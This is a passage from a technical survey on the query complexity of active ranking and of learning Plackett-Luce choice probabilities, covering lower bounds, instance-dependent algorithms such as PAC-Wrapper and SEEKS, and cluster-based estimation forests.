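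In *Active Ranking*, Saha and Gopalan prove the ranking bound using a list with one middle item of score R, about n/2 strong items of score R² and about n/2 weak items of score 1. An acceptable ranking puts all the strong items above the middle item and all the weak items below it. If one weak item becomes strong, a ranking that was correct for the old list has the middle item in a place that should now go to a strong item.

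If the new list has q strong items, there are q errors of this type, one for each strong item that the middle item could displace from the first q places. Only one can happen in any run. If the algorithm treats all labels alike, these errors are equally likely, so each has probability at most δ/q. The evidence needed to rule out each alternative list therefore rises from about ln(1/δ) to about ln(q/δ). Since q is about n/2 and any of about n/2 weak items could have changed, the total has the order stated above. The bound holds for both the additive and the multiplicative criterion.

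Saha and Gopalan state the theorem only for symmetric algorithms, whose behaviour does not depend on how the items are labelled. The worst-case bound still holds for any algorithm, because randomly shuffling the labels first makes the algorithm symmetric and preserves its guarantee. The bound then applies to the average number of queries over all labellings, so the original algorithm needs at least that many queries for some labelling.

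They conjecture that the logarithm for finding a near-best item should be ln(k/δ) if every query must show exactly k items, but this cannot be true in general. An algorithm can run Halving-Battle on full groups, carrying leftover items into the next round, until at most k items remain. It can then show this last group, filled up to k items if necessary, about (2k/ε²) ln(2k/δ) times and return the item with the most wins. The total number of queries is of order (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) + (k/ε²) ln(k/δ), so k adds more than a constant factor only if it is nearly as large as n.

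### Simulating a query with coin tosses

Ren and colleagues obtain their lower bounds in a different way, without assuming symmetry. They start from a 2012 result about coins of unknown bias by Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues. Finding ℓ coins whose biases are all within ε of the ℓ-th largest takes on the order of (n/ε²) ln(ℓ/δ) tosses in the worst case. Ren and colleagues show that coin tosses can simulate a Plackett-Luce query:

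1. Pick a coin at random from the subset and toss it.
2. If it comes up heads, report it as the winner.
3. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The chance that coin i wins is its bias divided by the total bias of the subset, which is the Plackett-Luce formula with biases as scores. For a subset of k coins, the average number of tosses is k divided by the total bias. If every bias is at least 1/C, this average is at most C for any subset size.

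An algorithm that finds a top-ℓ set in Q queries would therefore solve the coin problem in at most CQ tosses on average. The worst-case coins have biases within a constant factor of each other, so Q must be of order (n/ε²) ln(ℓ/δ). Ren and colleagues prove this for ℓ between 6 and n/2. The ranking bound follows because the first n/2 items of an ε-ranking form an ε-top-n/2 set.

In the simulation, one query can replace many coin tosses if all the items shown have low scores, but a bounded score ratio limits how many. If each coin's bias equals its answer's score in the running example (A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02, E = 0.01), a query about all five answers takes 5/2.43 ≈ 2.1 tosses on average. A query about only D and E takes an average of 2/0.03 ≈ 67, because both coins nearly always come up tails.

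### Reporting several favourites

Top-m feedback reduces all these bounds by a factor of m. By the chain rule for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the information in a sequence of draws is the sum of the information in each draw, given the earlier ones. Suppose a person ranks the m best of k nearly equal items. Item a is still available for the j-th draw with probability about (k − j + 1)/k. If it is, the draw provides information about it proportional to ε²/(k − j + 1). The expected information is therefore proportional to ε²/k for every j, so each later draw provides about as much information as the first, except when few items remain.

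The table gives orders of growth without constant factors. Saha and Gopalan prove the first row, and the third comes from their ranking paper. The second follows from the coin simulation, since m draws take at most mC tosses on average.

| Output | Winner feedback | Top-m feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best item | (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) | (n/(mε²)) ln(1/δ) |
| Top-ℓ set | (n/ε²) ln(ℓ/δ) | (n/(mε²)) ln(ℓ/δ) |
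| Ranking | (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) | (n/(mε²)) ln(n/δ) |

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar saving when an answer's log-score is a linear function of d known features. If people rank k answers in each of T queries, the error is at most of order d/√(kT), up to logarithmic factors. The number of queries sufficient for a given accuracy therefore falls as 1/k. Earlier guarantees in this setting did not improve with longer rankings, and some became worse. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of d/(k√T), which leaves open whether the number of queries could fall as fast as 1/k².

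These savings depend on a person making every draw in a ranking independently and with equal care. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives the extreme example that, under Plackett-Luce, a single ranking of several copies of A and several copies of B would provide several independent comparisons of A with B. The paper calls it improbable that a human evaluator would judge the copies independently, and warns that the benefit may be an artifact of the model.

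### What a ranking costs the person

A top-m response contains m choices, so collecting 1/m as many responses gives about the same total number of choices. Whether this saves time depends on how long people take to read the items and to order them.

The next table compares the information in responses about nearly equal items. A draw from j such items carries information proportional to 1 − 1/j. The table gives the total over the draws in each response, as a multiple of the information in one pairwise comparison.

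| Response | Pairwise wins after rank breaking | Information (pair = 1) | Information per item read (pair = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Favourite of 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Ranking of 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Favourite of 10 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Ranking of 10 | 45 | 14 | 2.8 |

A ranking of ten items gives 45 pairwise wins, but because the wins depend on one another, the ranking carries only about as much information as 14 independent comparisons.

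When items are very short, ordering them takes most of the time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Labels*, 2026) timed crowd workers who judged whether words were positive or negative. Picking one word out of four and labelling it took 6.5 seconds. Ranking all four and marking where the positive words ended took 17.3 seconds, or 2.7 times as long. According to the table, ranking four items gives 2.6 times as much information as picking a favourite from four, so the two methods yield about the same amount of information per second.

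Their simulations of learning to classify words support the same conclusion. Reaching 75% accuracy took 468 selections from four words or 191 rankings of four words. At the measured speeds, the selections would take about 51 minutes and the rankings about 55. Rankings reduced the number of queries by 59% but saved no time. The comparison is indirect because the goal was to train a classifier and every response also included labels.

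When items are longer, reading can take up most of a judge's time, as it did in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), where each web page took more than 20 seconds to read. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question, and only 36 seconds more when they also marked passages in both answers. The paper attributes this small increase to the careful reading that a simple choice already requires.

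If reading takes nearly all the time, the last column of the table applies. Asking only for the favourite of four long answers then yields 25% less information per minute than showing pairs, while asking for a full ranking of the four yields nearly twice as much as pairs. None of these studies timed rankings of several long answers, and people may have to reread answers to rank them, which would reduce the gain.

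At 419 seconds per comparison, the lower bound of 6,600 comparisons would take about 770 hours of work, and the 1.3 million in Trace-the-Best's schedule would take about 150,000 hours.

### Lists on which larger subsets help

The claim that subset size does not matter applies to the worst case, in which nearly all the items are almost equally good. At ε = 0.05, the scores in the worst-case lists for finding a near-best item differ by a factor of at most 1.49. On a list with a few strong items and many very weak ones, larger subsets can help a great deal, even with winner feedback.

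Suppose one item out of 1,000 has a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0.001. A knockout tournament with one query per group of ten takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 queries. The strong item wins each of its three groups with probability 1/1.009, so it wins the tournament with probability 0.97. A knockout with pairs succeeds with probability 0.99 but takes 999 queries, nine times as many. Larger subsets help here because each response eliminates nine items with little risk of eliminating the strong one.

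Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, determine when such savings are possible. They study exact recovery of the top ℓ items when each query may show up to k items and returns the winner. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed for a given list of scores is

n/k + ℓ + (θ_[ℓ+1] + … + θ_[n])/θ_[ℓ]

plus terms that depend on how close the other scores are to those at the cut between the top ℓ and the rest. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm knows all the scores but not which item has which.

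Only the first term, the number of queries needed to show every item once, depends on the subset size. It falls from n/2 for pairs to n/k for subsets of k items. The saving is large only if all the other terms are much smaller than n. In the example with 1,000 items, the sum of the weak scores divided by the strong score is 0.999, so n/k dominates.

A bounded score ratio rules this out. If no score is more than C times another, each term in the sum is at least 1/C, so the sum is at least (n − ℓ)/C. For constant C and ℓ up to n/2, every list then requires at least on the order of n queries, however large the subsets are. Ren and colleagues adopted the assumption partly for this reason and partly to avoid the large logarithmic factor in the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, which they give as (ln n)¹⁴ for its default settings.

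Some algorithms benefit from larger subsets even under this assumption. In simulations with ten items and C = 10, Ren and colleagues found that PDTR and TournamentKSelection needed fewer queries as the subsets grew. Going from pairs to subsets of five lowers PDTR's upper bound on the number of queries by a factor of about ten. Seeing which of five nearly equal items is chosen gives only 1.6 times as much information as seeing which of two is chosen, so most of the reduction in the bound comes from PDTR's inefficiency with randomly drawn pairs.

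## Query counts that depend on how far apart the items are

A worst-case bound such as (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) gives the same number of queries for every list of n items, although some lists are far easier than others. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* illustrates this with two lists. On the easy list, the best item scores 1 and all the others score 0.01, so the best item wins 99% of its pairwise contests. On the close list, the others score 0.99 and the best item wins only 50.25%. One comparison is usually enough to order the best item and a rival correctly on the easy list, but on the close list it takes about 65,000 comparisons to get the order right nine times in ten.

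The difference lies in the gap between the best item and each rival,

Δ_i = 1 − θ_i,

which is 0.99 for every rival on the easy list and 0.01 on the close list. A bound that depends on the gaps is called instance-dependent. Exact recovery (ε = 0) needs such a bound, because the gaps can be arbitrarily small and no fixed number of queries is enough for every list.

### PAC-Wrapper

PAC-Wrapper, the algorithm that Saha and Gopalan propose for finding the exact best item, does not know the gaps. It starts with a large tolerance and halves it from phase to phase. In phase s the tolerance is ε_s = 1/2^(s+2) and the error probability is δ_s = δ/(120s³). Each phase has three steps:

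1. Find a reference item b that is near-best at tolerance ε_s, using a knockout tournament similar to Divide-and-Battle.
2. Group the other surviving items with b, as in Beat-the-Pivot, and query each group about (2Θ̂/ε_s²) ln(k/δ_s) times. Here Θ̂ is an upper estimate of the group's total score relative to b.
3. Discard every item whose win rate against b is below 1/2 − ε_s.

The algorithm stops when one item is left. The best item survives because it beats any reference item at least half the time, so its win rate is very unlikely to fall below the threshold. A rival i's probability of beating the best item is Δ_i/(2(2 − Δ_i)) below 1/2, so i drops out once ε_s is clearly smaller than that gap.

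In this example, both lists have n = 100, k = 10 and δ = 0.05. On the easy list, each of the 99 rivals beats the best item with probability 0.01. This is below the first phase's threshold of 0.375, so they all drop out in that phase. On the close list, each rival beats the best item with probability 0.4975, so none drops out until the seventh phase, when the threshold reaches 0.4980.

The proven bound on the number of queries is, up to a constant factor,

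(Θ_[k]/k) × sum over i ≥ 2 of max(1, 1/Δ_i²) ln((k/δ) ln(1/Δ_i)),

where item 1 is the best, Θ_[k] is the sum of the k largest scores, and the inner logarithm counts as at least 1. That logarithm reflects the number of phases. An item with gap Δ_i survives for about log₂(1/Δ_i) of them, and later phases have smaller error probabilities.

The factor Θ_[k]/k appears because a reference item with a score near 1 wins about 1/Θ of its queries, where Θ is the total score of the items in the query, and each win counts as a win over all k − 1 other items. When all the items have nearly equal scores, Θ is about k, which cancels the benefit of comparing k − 1 items at once. When the other items are very weak, Θ is about 1 and the benefit remains. The factor therefore lies between 1/k and 1.

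| | Easy list | Close list |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ_i | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Θ_[10]/10 | 0.109 | 0.991 |
| Sum of 1/Δ_i² | 101 | 990,000 |
| Upper bound without logarithms | 11 | 981,000 |
| Lower bound without logarithms | 10 | 980,000 |

The constants make the actual query counts much higher. With their printed values, step 2 takes about 28,000 queries on the easy list and 2.3 billion on the close list. On the close list, finding the reference items takes several hundred times as many queries as step 2, because the tournament starts with a tolerance of only 3ε_s/32.

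If a near-best item is acceptable, the algorithm can stop once ε_s reaches the tolerance ε, and max(Δ_i, ε) replaces Δ_i in the bound. In simulations with k = 5, its query count levelled off when ε fell below the smallest gap, while Divide-and-Battle's query count kept growing as 1/ε².

The bound adds a separate term for each item, so one close rival does not increase the terms for the other items. Suppose the best of 100 items has a score of 1, one rival has a score of 0.99, and the other 98 have scores of 0.01. For pairwise queries, the sum is about 10,100. The bound for PLPAC, the quicksort-based method of Szörényi and colleagues, multiplies the largest term by the number of items, which gives 1,000,000.

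### Where the upper and lower bounds differ

The lower bound uses the same change-of-measure argument as the worst-case bound, but starts from the actual list. For each rival a, the argument compares this list with an alternative in which a's score is slightly above 1. The responses must provide at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) of evidence against this alternative. A query provides evidence only if it shows a, and then at most about Δ_a²/Θ, where Θ is the total score of the items in the query.

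Now multiply the evidence about each rival by θ_a/Δ_a². The weighted evidence from one query adds up to at most the sum of θ_a/Θ over the rivals shown, which cannot exceed 1 whatever subset the algorithm chooses. The expected number of queries is therefore at least

ln(1/(2.4δ)) × sum over a ≥ 2 of θ_a/Δ_a².

(The theorem has θ_aθ_1 in the numerator, which equals θ_a because the best score, θ_1, is 1.) For the close list at δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.1 million queries.

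The sum is only about 1 for the easy list, so a different requirement determines the lower bound there. A single loss to the best item doesn't rule out that an item is slightly better, because a slightly better item would still lose about half the time. Ruling this out takes on the order of ln(1/δ) losses per item, and each query produces at most k − 1 losses. The lower bound is therefore the larger of the sum and a term of order (n/k) ln(1/δ).

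On both lists, the upper and lower bounds agree apart from constants and logarithms. They do not agree this closely in general, although Saha and Gopalan say that they do. Suppose that among 1,000 items the best has a score of 1, nine have 0.5 and 990 have 0.001, again with k = 10. Without logarithms, the upper bound is 565 and the lower bound is 100. With k − 1 items at 0.5 and enough weak ones, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound grows in proportion to k.

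At least part of this difference comes from the proof of the upper bound. The proof counts the queries for every group as if that group contained the k strongest items, although the algorithm makes fewer queries to weak groups.

Top-m feedback divides the 1/Δ_i² terms in both bounds by m. It does not reduce the (n/k) ln(1/δ) term, because each item must still appear often enough.

### A fixed budget

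Sometimes the number of queries Q is fixed in advance, and the aim is to make the probability of returning the wrong item as small as possible. Uniform-Allocation, from the same paper, works like Halving-Battle but spends the same number of queries on every group in every round. With winner feedback, its error probability is at most of order

log₂ n × exp(−QΔ_min² / (16(2n + k log₂ k))),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The lower bound for algorithms that treat all labels alike is of order exp(−2Q/H), where H is the sum of θ_a²/Δ_a² over the rivals.

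For small k, the upper bound has n/Δ_min² in place of H. On the close list the two are nearly equal, at 1,000,000 and 970,000. On the list with a single close rival, n/Δ_min² is still 1,000,000 but H is only 9,800. Saha and Gopalan leave open which of the two better reflects the number of queries needed.

### Exact top sets by elimination

The difficulty of finding the top ℓ items depends on how far each item is from the cut between places ℓ and ℓ + 1. Let g_i be the absolute difference between 1/2 and the probability that item i beats the nearest item on the other side of the cut. The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/g_i². The table gives this sum for the running example (A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02, E = 0.01).

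| Exact target | Sum of 1/g_i² |
|---|---|
| Best item | 2,930 |
| Top 2 | 143 |
| Top 3 | 22 |
| Top 4 | 85 |

Finding the top two items takes about a twentieth as many comparisons as finding the best one, because the algorithm doesn't have to determine which of A and B is better.

SEEKS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2020, finds the exact top set from pairwise comparisons. It requires only strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, so it works under Bradley-Terry. Its tolerance α starts at 1/2 and halves each round:

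1. Find a pivot whose win probability against the ℓ-th best item is within α/3 of 1/2. To do so, select a near-correct top set and take a near-worst item from it.
2. Compare every undecided item with the pivot.
3. Accept items that beat the pivot by a clear margin, discard those that lose by a clear margin, and keep the rest for the next round.

The margin is also α/3, which allows for the pivot's distance from the ℓ-th best item. SEEKS stops when it has accepted ℓ items or discarded all but ℓ. The expected number of comparisons is at most of order

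sum over i of (1/g_i²)(ln(n/δ) + ln ln(1/g_i)).

Ren and colleagues proved the lower bound only for Thurstone's model with utilities between 0 and 1, and its main term has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(n/δ). They conjecture that the correct logarithm is ln(ℓ/δ). For ℓ = 1, they have a separate algorithm without the extra ln n.

They also simulated comparisons from two real datasets, an Irish election with 12 candidates and a set of 28 web pages. Neither dataset satisfies the two assumptions, so they treated the Borda ranking as the true ranking. Every run of their algorithms returned the correct set.

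### A game over boundary pairs

SEEKS's bound has an unspecified constant, which may hide a large inefficiency. In 2026, Goldberger and Rudi developed an algorithm whose number of comparisons matches the lower bound, including the constant, as δ goes to 0.

A boundary pair consists of one item in the true top set and one outside it. With n items and a top set of size ℓ, there are ℓ(n − ℓ) boundary pairs, or 475 of the 4,950 pairs when n = 100 and ℓ = 5. Any list of scores with a different top set must reverse or tie at least one boundary pair. To be sure of the top set, an algorithm therefore has to rule out a reversal of each boundary pair.

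This leads to a game between two players who know the true scores. The designer decides what share of the comparisons each pair of items receives, including pairs on the same side of the cut, which can provide indirect evidence. The adversary picks a boundary pair and the list of scores that reverses or ties it while remaining hardest to distinguish from the truth. The payoff to the designer is the average evidence per comparison against that list, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let Γ* be the largest payoff the designer can guarantee. As δ goes to 0, every algorithm that meets the exact guarantee needs at least about

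ln(1/δ) / Γ*

comparisons on average.

If A and B are the only items, there is only one pair to compare, and the alternative hardest to rule out is a tie. A comparison then provides 0.00139 nats of evidence, so 1/Γ* is about 720. At δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 comparisons.

In practice the scores are unknown, so the algorithm learns the solution of the game while collecting data. After each comparison it fits the scores by maximum likelihood and uses the fit to identify the boundary pairs. It then picks one boundary pair at random and finds the alternative scores that reverse the pair's order and are hardest to distinguish from the fit. It shifts the designer's shares towards comparisons that would distinguish the two, and the adversary's weights towards the boundary pairs that are easiest to reverse. It next compares the pair furthest behind its planned share, with a small allowance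 that keeps every pair in use.

The algorithm stops when, for every boundary pair, the best fit is sufficiently more likely than the best fit that reverses the pair. Checking all boundary pairs is slow for long lists, but the algorithm does not have to do it after every comparison.

Goldberger and Rudi tested the algorithm with δ = 0.01 and 100 runs per setting. They varied n with ℓ = 5, and varied ℓ with n = 100. The competitors were two versions of SEEKS and the Borda-score algorithm from *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016). All the algorithms returned the correct set in every run, but their numbers of comparisons depended on how the data were generated:

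- With log-scores drawn at random between −5 and 5, and at least 0.02 apart at the cut, the new algorithm needed the fewest comparisons for all values of n and ℓ.
- With log-scores spaced 0.1 apart, it needed nearly as few as a version that knew the best shares from the start. However, its number of comparisons rose with n, while SEEKS's did not.
- With win probabilities that satisfied strong transitivity but fitted no list of scores, it remained competitive, though it again lost ground as n grew.

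### Ordinary error probabilities

The algorithm is guaranteed to match the lower bound only in the limit as δ goes to 0, and δ = 0.01 can be very far from that limit. This is because the stopping rule's threshold is ln(1/δ) plus two terms that do not contain δ. One is proportional to the sum of the squared log-scores, and the other grows with the number of items and, slowly, with the number of comparisons.

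For 100 items with log-scores 0.1 apart, after 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the two extra terms add up to at least 460 for any value of the free constant that balances them. At δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and it would be similar in size to the extra terms only for δ around 10⁻²⁰⁰. Goldberger and Rudi call the threshold the algorithm's main weakness at moderate δ. In some cases the threshold is so loose that existing methods beat even the version that is given the best shares.

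They also bound how fast the algorithm approaches the limit. With the settings in their simulations, the excess over 1/Γ*, per unit of ln(1/δ), shrinks at least as fast as ln(1/δ) to the power −0.2, apart from slower-growing factors. To halve this bound, ln(1/δ) must grow 32-fold, for example from δ = 0.01 to δ = 10⁻⁶⁴. The algorithm may converge faster than the bound guarantees.

The SEEKS bound, by contrast, holds at every δ below 1/2, but its constant is unknown and it still includes the extra ln n. At δ = 0.01, a user cannot tell from either theorem which algorithm will need fewer comparisons on a particular list, so simulations on similar lists are a better guide.

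### Exact full rankings

To rank every item exactly, an algorithm must separate each item from its neighbours. Let g_i now be the smallest amount by which item i's win probability against any other item differs from 1/2. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, prove that under strong transitivity pairwise comparisons can find the exact ranking with a number of comparisons of order

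sum over i of (1/g_i²)(ln ln(1/g_i) + ln(n/δ)).

Their algorithm inserts the items one at a time into a sorted list by a noisy binary search. It begins each insertion with a guess at the item's gap and uses that guess to set how often to repeat each comparison. If the guess is too large, the search will probably either find the right place or return an inconclusive result, in which case the algorithm tries again with a smaller guess.

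A lower bound of the same order holds under Plackett-Luce if δ is small enough compared with 1/n or the gaps are not too unequal. This bound is the same for subsets of any size k, up to a constant factor. But larger subsets help when responses are almost free of noise, and about n ln n/ln k queries are then enough.

For the running example, the sum of 1/g_i² is about 3,010, only slightly more than the sum for finding the best item, because separating A from B accounts for most of both sums. In longer lists, the sum depends on how the scores are spaced. The table compares scores spaced equally from 1/n to 1 with scores that fall by a third from each item to the next.

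| Items | Equal steps | Each score two-thirds of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,760 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5.5 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 billion | 100,000 |

With equal steps between scores, ten times as many items make the sum about a thousand times larger. There are ten times as many gaps, each about a tenth as wide, and each gap's contribution to the sum grows with the inverse square of its width. With a constant ratio between scores, neighbours stay equally far apart in win probability, so the sum grows only in proportion to n. However, the 100th item then has a score of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

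Such lists cannot occur when the score ratio is bounded by C, because all n log-scores must fit into an interval of length ln C. The sum of 1/g_i² is smallest, up to a constant factor, when the log-scores are evenly spaced, and even then it is of order n³/(ln C)². Every list with a bounded score ratio therefore needs at least on the order of n³ queries. A 2018 paper by Ren and colleagues had given n² as the minimum for every list and n³ ln n for the worst case.

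Allowing a tolerance avoids this growth. For 100 scores in equal steps, n/ε² is 40,000 at a win-probability tolerance of 0.05, compared with 5.5 million for the exact ranking. When the gaps between scores are wide, the exact algorithm may finish first. Ren and colleagues suggest running a PAC algorithm and an exact one in parallel and returning the ranking from whichever finishes first. This takes at most about twice as many queries as running the faster algorithm alone.

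## Learning the choice probabilities of every subset

Predicting how often people will choose C from {B, C, D} takes more than an exact ranking. Chierichetti and colleagues estimate scores that predict the choice probabilities on every subset of the n items at once. Their example is a streaming service that shows many short rows of films, such as action films or films similar to one the viewer has just watched. The rows change constantly, so the service cannot collect separate data for each. It also needs probabilities, not just an order, to decide how many films to show. If four films have high scores and the other six in the row have almost no chance of being chosen, the service may prefer to show only the four.

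### Two distances between models

Write Pr(i | S) for the true probability that item i wins in subset S, and Q(i | S) for the prediction from the estimated scores. The total variation distance on S is

½ × sum over i in S of |Pr(i | S) − Q(i | S)|.

This is the largest error in the predicted probability that the winner belongs to some group of items. The distance between the two models is the largest value over all subsets. (Chierichetti and colleagues use the sum without the ½, which only changes constants.)

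Their multiplicative distance is stricter. It is at most ε if every subset S has a part S′ with two properties:

- For every item i in S′, Q(i | S) lies between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times Pr(i | S).
- The items of S outside S′ have a total probability of at most ε under both models.

This distance concerns the size of each probability, unlike the multiplicative criterion for rankings. Suppose an item wins 10% of the choices from some subset. A total variation distance of 0.05 allows predictions from 5% to 15%, while a multiplicative distance of 0.05 allows only 9.5% to 10.5%. A multiplicative distance of ε also limits the total variation distance to 1.5ε.

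### Why good estimates on the full set or on pairs are not enough

Estimates that fit the full set can be badly wrong on a small subset. In the paper's example, three items have scores 1 − ε, ε/2 and ε/2, and an algorithm estimates them as 1 − ε, 3ε/4 and ε/4. For ε = 0.05, the true winning probabilities on the full set are 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and the predicted ones are 0.95, 0.0375 and 0.0125. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.0125. But when people see only the two weak items, each wins half the time, while the estimated scores give one of them a 75% chance. Making ε smaller reduces the error on the full set but leaves the error on the pair at 0.25.

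Small errors on pairs can also add up in a large subset. Suppose one item out of 1,000 has a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0.001, but the estimated model gives the weak items 0.002. The model's predictions for two weak items are exactly right. Against the strong item, a weak item wins with probability 0.001 and the model predicts 0.002, so no pair has an error above 0.001. But on the full set, the strong item wins with probability 0.50 and the model predicts 0.33, because it overestimates the scores of all 999 weak items.

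Chierichetti and colleagues use a similar list to prove that an additive error bound on pairs must be about ε/n to guarantee accuracy ε on all subsets. The 2018 method of Falahatgar and colleagues, which estimates every pairwise win probability, would therefore need on the order of n⁴ log n/ε² queries to give that guarantee.

### Ratios, and when to ignore them

Relative accuracy carries over from pairs to subsets much better. Dividing the Plackett-Luce formula through by θ_i gives

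Pr(i | S) = 1 / (sum over j in S of θ_j/θ_i),

so if every ratio of scores is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε, every predicted probability is accurate to within about the same factor.

A very large score ratio need not be estimated accurately. If the true odds of one item over another are e¹⁰⁰⁰ and the estimated odds are e¹⁰⁰, the log-score gap is off by 900, yet both models predict a practically certain win. More generally, the items in a subset that have less than ε/n times the score of its strongest item together win at most a fraction ε of the choices. An algorithm can treat their scores as negligible in any subset that contains the strong item, although it still has to compare the weak items with one another.

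A simple method is therefore to estimate the ratio for every pair to within 1 ± ε or establish that it exceeds n/ε. At a ratio of n/ε, the weaker item wins only about once in n/ε queries, and an accurate estimate needs on the order of 1/ε² of its wins. The method therefore needs about (n/ε³) log n queries per pair and n³ log n/ε³ in total. The remaining work is to reduce the number of pairs and avoid querying the most lopsided ones.

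### Rough sorting and clusters

The algorithm of Chierichetti and colleagues begins with a loose noisy sort, in which each item has at least two-thirds of the score of any item placed below it. This tolerance does not depend on ε, so the sort uses on the order of n log n queries.

The algorithm then forms clusters, working up from the bottom of the list. The lowest item becomes the centre of the first cluster. Each later item joins the current cluster if its estimated score is at most about three times the centre's, and otherwise becomes the centre of a new cluster. The threshold depends on a parameter, and these figures use the paper's choice of 1/2. Every item ends up within a factor of four of its centre, and each centre has at least twice the score of the centre below it. Because no ratio inside a cluster is extreme, estimating each item's ratio to its centre to within 1 ± ε takes on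 the order of n log n/ε² queries.

In the running example, the scores are A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02 and E = 0.01. E is the first centre, and D joins its cluster. C's score is 50 times E's, so C starts a second cluster, which B and A join.

### The estimation forest

The algorithm still has to relate the clusters to one another. It stores its estimates on a forest, a network of items without loops, in which each link carries the estimated ratio of two scores. Multiplying the ratios along a path gives the ratio between the items at its ends. For D and A the path runs through E and C:

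θ_D/θ_A = (θ_D/θ_E) × (θ_E/θ_C) × (θ_C/θ_A) = 2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02.

Errors multiply along the path too. In a chain of 100 nearly equal items, if every estimated ratio between neighbours were 1% too high, the estimated ratio between the ends would be 2.7 times its true value. Keeping a path of d links accurate to within ε requires an accuracy of about ε/d on each link, which takes d² times as many queries per link as an accuracy of ε. Clustering removes the long chains of nearly equal items, but a chain of centres could still put about log₂(n/ε) links between two items whose ratio matters, or 11 links for n = 100 and ε = 0.05.

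Linking every centre to a single pivot would make all paths short, but some ratios might then be too large to estimate. Adding shortcuts to a chain would create loops, and two paths between the same items could give contradictory ratios. The algorithm instead decides on the links as it collects data:

1. Start from the highest centre and compare it with the centres below it, one after another, linking it to each.
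2. Stop when the current centre is so strong that it would win at least a fraction 1 − ε of the choices against the next cluster and everything below it combined.
3. Continue from the lowest centre linked so far. If that centre is also too strong for the next one, leave a gap and start a new tree at the next centre.

If two items are at most five links apart, the ratio along their path is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± ε, because the algorithm estimates each link to within ε/10. If they are further apart, or in different trees, the combined score of the weaker item and everything in its cluster or below is at most ε times the stronger item's score. Errors on long paths therefore have little effect on the predictions.

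The algorithm computes the final scores by giving one centre in each tree a score of 1 and multiplying outwards along the links. It then scales down the scores in each lower tree until the largest is ε/n times the smallest score in the trees above. It outputs log-scores because the scores may span too many orders of magnitude to store efficiently.

### Why the cost grows no faster than sorting

Comparing two distant centres can take many queries, but only a few comparisons need that many. For the centre of cluster j, let Z_j be the number of items in that cluster, plus half the number in the next cluster down, a quarter of the number in the one after, and so on. The weights halve at each step because scores at least halve from one centre to the next.

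The algorithm treats a ratio as infinite once it is somewhat above Z_j/ε. By the same reasoning as for the simple method, each comparison then takes at most on the order of (Z_j/ε³) log n queries, and the algorithm compares each centre with at most two higher ones. The sum of Z_j over all clusters counts each item at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times, so it is at most 2n. The whole forest therefore takes on the order of n log n/ε³ queries, with the same dependence on n as the initial sort.

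Total variation requires less accuracy than the multiplicative distance on lopsided links, such as the one between C and E. D and E together win 5.7% of the choices from {C, D, E}. If the estimated ratio of E to C were 50% too high, the model would predict 8.3%, an error of less than 0.03. By a rough normal approximation, estimating the ratio to within 50% takes about 800 comparisons of C with E. Because D and E together win too often for both to count as negligible, the multiplicative distance at ε = 0.05 requires the ratio to be accurate to within about 5%, which takes about 80,000 comparisons.

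A second algorithm uses this slack. It links neighbouring centres in chains, allows more error on more lopsided links, and breaks the chain where the lower centre almost never wins. Paths along a chain can be long, but an error on a link affects only the share of choices won by items below it, and these shares shrink quickly enough to keep the total error within ε. This reduces the number of queries to the order of n log n/ε².

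| Method | Distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Additive estimates for all pairs | total variation | n⁴ log n/ε² |
| Ratios for all pairs | multiplicative | n³ log n/ε³ |
| Clusters with a chain of centres | multiplicative | n² log³ n/ε³ |
| Estimation forest | multiplicative | n log n/ε³ |
| Chains with looser links | total variation | n log n/ε² |

The last two rates hold when δ is 1/n or any fixed power of it.

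### Matching lower bounds

No algorithm can improve on the last two rates by more than a constant factor. The proof turns each of n/2 biased coins into a pair of items, one for heads and one for tails, and gives the pairs vastly different score levels. The winner of any query comes from the highest-scoring pair in the subset, so each query provides at most one coin toss. A model that is accurate on every pair identifies the half of the coins with the largest biases. Finding that half takes on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) tosses, by the same 2012 result that Ren and colleagues used.

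For the multiplicative distance, the coins come up heads with probability only about 8ε. Estimating this to within a factor of 1 ± ε requires an error of order ε², which the proof shows takes on the order of 1/ε³ tosses per coin, apart from the logarithm.

The conference version by Chierichetti and colleagues left a gap between an upper bound of n log n/ε³ and a lower bound of n log n/ε². Their revised paper closes this gap for both distances. They obtained the faster total variation algorithm and the stronger multiplicative lower bound after long exchanges with the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, and wrote the final proofs themselves.

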